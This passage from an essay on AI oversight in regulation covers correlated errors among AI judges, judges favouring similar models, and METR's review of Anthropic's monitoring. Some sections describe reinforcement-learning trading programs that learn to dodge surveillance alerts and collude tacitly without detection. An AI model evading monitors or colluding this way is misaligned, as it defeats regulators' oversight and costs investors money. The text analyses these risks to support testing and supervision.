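Random guessing is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. Two students who had never met would probably choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The 60% also can't be used as *ρ* in the formula, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

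Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that combines the two. They started from an older measure,

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. When two models have the same error rate, *k* equals the *ρ* in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and so that it takes account of how confident each model was.

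Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Those models are old by now. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones as judges, including leading commercial models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each judge chose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of answers. The last column shows how many independent judges a panel is worth, calculated as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges.

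| Panel | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, from five small models with two sets of instructions each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| All six leading models plus the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet together they provide less than one and a half judges' worth of independent evidence. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, any two of them would both be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs they judge, about 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if the errors were independent.

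Part of the correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the researchers will count that as a shared error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent, judges that seemed 92% accurate would show a correlation of about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues changed labels at random and found that this hardly affected the result for their ten small-model judges. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels matter little, which isn't true of judges that are right 92% of the time. The true correlation among the leading models may therefore be well below 0.56.

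Forecasts are easier to score, because the event either happens or doesn't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Surprising events also raise the correlation, since they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, all of these studies found substantially more overlap than independent checkers would show, despite using different tasks and models. None of them measured how often a bank's system and its supervisor's system miss the same breach, which a regulator would need to know.

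### Judges that prefer models like themselves

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and those of one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Some of the general pattern arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

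An AI judge without an answer key compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found this effect, and also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked correct answers as wrong. A regulator's AI could therefore rate a bank's system highly because both make the same mistake about the rules, and mark down a bank whose system interprets the rules more accurately than the regulator's AI does.

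Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation and didn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To prove it, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do well. Their similarity measure also relies on multiple-choice questions, which supervisors rarely face.

### How a trading program can learn to avoid alerts

The calculations so far treat breaches as fixed, but supervised parties change their behavior. When the supervised party is a program, its behavior can change without anyone at the firm intending to evade the rules.

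Firms can train a trading program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions, receives a score such as its profit, and repeats whatever scored well. If the firm lowers the score whenever surveillance software raises an alert, the program learns to avoid alerts. It may stop its misconduct or switch to misconduct that the software doesn't recognise, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

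Suppose the program tries 1,000 strategies. A hundred of them break the rules, and the surveillance software recognises 90 of those, so the program drops them. The other ten are only 1% of the strategies it tried, but if breaking the rules pays well, they may be the most profitable ones left, and the program will use them the most. The software would then catch none of the breaches in the market, even though it would still catch 90% of them in a test on all 1,000 strategies.

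This is a form of Goodhart's law, which Danielsson and Uthemann applied to banks whose managers look for gaps in a rule. A trained program can exploit such gaps without anyone looking for them, so a compliance officer who read every email at the firm would find no plan to deceive anyone.

### Collusion without an agreement

The most studied example is collusion, in which competitors hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which traders with private information used reinforcement learning. Without communicating or agreeing on anything, the trading programs earned more than competition would allow by what *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes as "under-reacting to information".

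A simplified example shows why holding back is profitable. Two funds each discover that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. Every 10,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 each | $106.67 | $111,111 each |
| Both hold back | 25,000 each | $105.00 | $125,000 each |
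| Only one holds back | 37,500 and 25,000 | $106.25 | $140,625 and $93,750 |

In the first row, neither fund could gain by changing its own order. Both earn more in the second row, but each is then tempted to buy extra. When both hold back, the price also stays further below the share's real value, so the people who sell to the funds get less, and everyone else learns less from the price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which programs come to hold back. One is punishment, where if one program buys extra, the other trades aggressively for a while. In the example, the fund that buys extra gains $15,625 once and then loses $13,889 in every round of full competition, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make buying extra unprofitable. According to the survey, this works only if prices aren't too efficient and the traders' information advantage isn't too large.

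The other way, which the economists call "artificial stupidity", needs no punishment. It arises because the programs share a bias in how they learn. For example, each might try aggressive trading a few times, lose money through bad luck, and never try it again. If they all learn this way, they all end up cautious. This can happen even in efficient markets. The supervised parties' errors are then correlated, and the survey warns that markets that cope well with traders' random mistakes may not cope with shared ones.

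Surveillance software would have trouble detecting either kind of collusion. Each order looks like a careful purchase, and none are cancelled, as they would be in spoofing. The funds exchange no messages, whereas software trained on past cases would have learned from human colluders who talked to each other. Even if a regulator did spot the pattern, it might not be able to call it a breach, because rules against collusion generally require some sort of agreement.

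Other simulations have produced similar results. In Cont and Xiong's *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), learning programs acted as market makers, the traders who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. The programs settled on a wider gap between the two prices than competition would produce. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) simulated two identical firms that used programs to set prices for their products. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. 50,000 periods would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices daily, but 14 hours for a program that trades every second.

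These results come from simulations, which are simpler than real markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results disappeared once researchers added random noise. It also notes that better learning methods might make collusion harder, because a program that keeps experimenting tends to disrupt it. Frick's simulated customers respond to prices without any randomness, so his result doesn't show whether collusion would survive noise. Collusion by trading programs is a plausible risk, but simulations can't show how common it is.

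A regulator could look for collusion between trading programs by testing the programs instead of waiting for suspicious trades. It could put copies of a firm's program into a simulated market where it knows the competitive price, and measure how far the market price ends up from that level. It could then make one copy trade aggressively for a moment and see whether the others retaliate. In a real market, the regulator doesn't know the competitive price, so surveillance data alone might never reveal the gap.

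### What defenders say in reply

Defenders of AI checkers can accept most of this and still prefer them to human review, the realistic alternative. At one minute each, reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would take a person about 4,700 years of full-time work. People who read a random 1% of a bank's files and made no mistakes would catch about 1% of the breaches that the bank's own model had missed. A second model whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's would catch 45% of them. By that comparison, a checker with serious weaknesses is still worth having, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof that there are no problems.

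They also argue that a regulator can choose a checker that differs from the system it checks. Some evidence supports this. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude. Song also lacks the raw output of Claude's reviews, which makes those results harder to verify. The best combination still missed more than 40% of the errors.

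Hossain and colleagues found a larger difference between strong and weak models than between companies. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. Based on their accuracy figures and a version of the formula for unequal error rates, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of pairs, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. But the small model would disagree with the leading model on about 35% of pairs, compared with 11% for two leading models, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

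AI judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Unclear marking rules may have misled both kinds. If so, a regulator could gain more by clarifying its rules than by buying another model.

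Different data may help more than a different model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of AI judges, found that using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one didn't make up for source material it wasn't given. HMRC's payroll check worked because it drew on records that airlines had no part in. A regulator that relies on a bank's own description of its trades will miss whatever the bank left out, however good the regulator's model is. It would do better with the exchange's records of the same trades.

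The defenders' last point is that AI checkers are easy to test. A regulator can run one on thousands of planted cases overnight, which it couldn't ask of an inspector. It can also measure the correlation between its own model's errors and those of the bank's model. When each misses 10% of 1,000 planted breaches, the regulator would expect both to miss about 10 of them if their errors are independent and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5. Running one model several times, as in the study of bond prospectuses, can't reveal this correlation. However, a trading program might still find a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to plant.

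### What METR concluded about Anthropic's monitoring

An outsider needs access to run such tests, and AI developers decide how much to give. In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

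The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's report, so they didn't test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, the company's veto makes this a weaker arrangement than Britain's National Audit Office examining HMRC.

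### What carries over from welfare and tax

Base rates matter just as much when the supervised party is an AI system. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the search ended with four incidents. Staff who see thousands of false alarms may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's early search also missed an incident because it didn't cover the right transcripts, much as a tax office misses cash income that appears in none of its records.

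Two models trained on similar text could share assumptions and approve each other's mistakes, much as Australia's quality checks passed the unlawful benefit cancellations. A regulator therefore needs to compare the result with something neither model produced, such as the statute or a random sample that people examine from scratch.

Complaints can expose an oversight body's mistakes when its AI checks people, but they are less reliable when it checks other AI systems. The tribunal cases against Robodebt began with people who knew they didn't owe the money. A bank will also object to a false accusation against its model, and it can afford better lawyers than a benefit claimant, but it has no reason to report a breach that the regulator's model missed. The victims may not notice the breach either. If two trading programs widen a price gap so that an investor pays one cent more per share, she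 loses $5 on 500 shares and has no way of knowing it. Over a million such trades, investors lose $5 million, and no complaint reaches the regulator.

Regulators have to replace complaints with tests, and they can test AI systems more extensively than they could test people. A regulator could run a bank's model through 10,000 invented situations to see when it gives deceptive answers, which an agency can't do with a claimant. The test wouldn't violate anyone's privacy or interrupt payments that someone needs for rent. The regulator would need the right to demand the model, staff who can run it, and some assurance that the model behaves the same way in the test as in actual use. It would also have to repeat the test after every update, because a single update can change how the bank's system behaves in every branch overnight.
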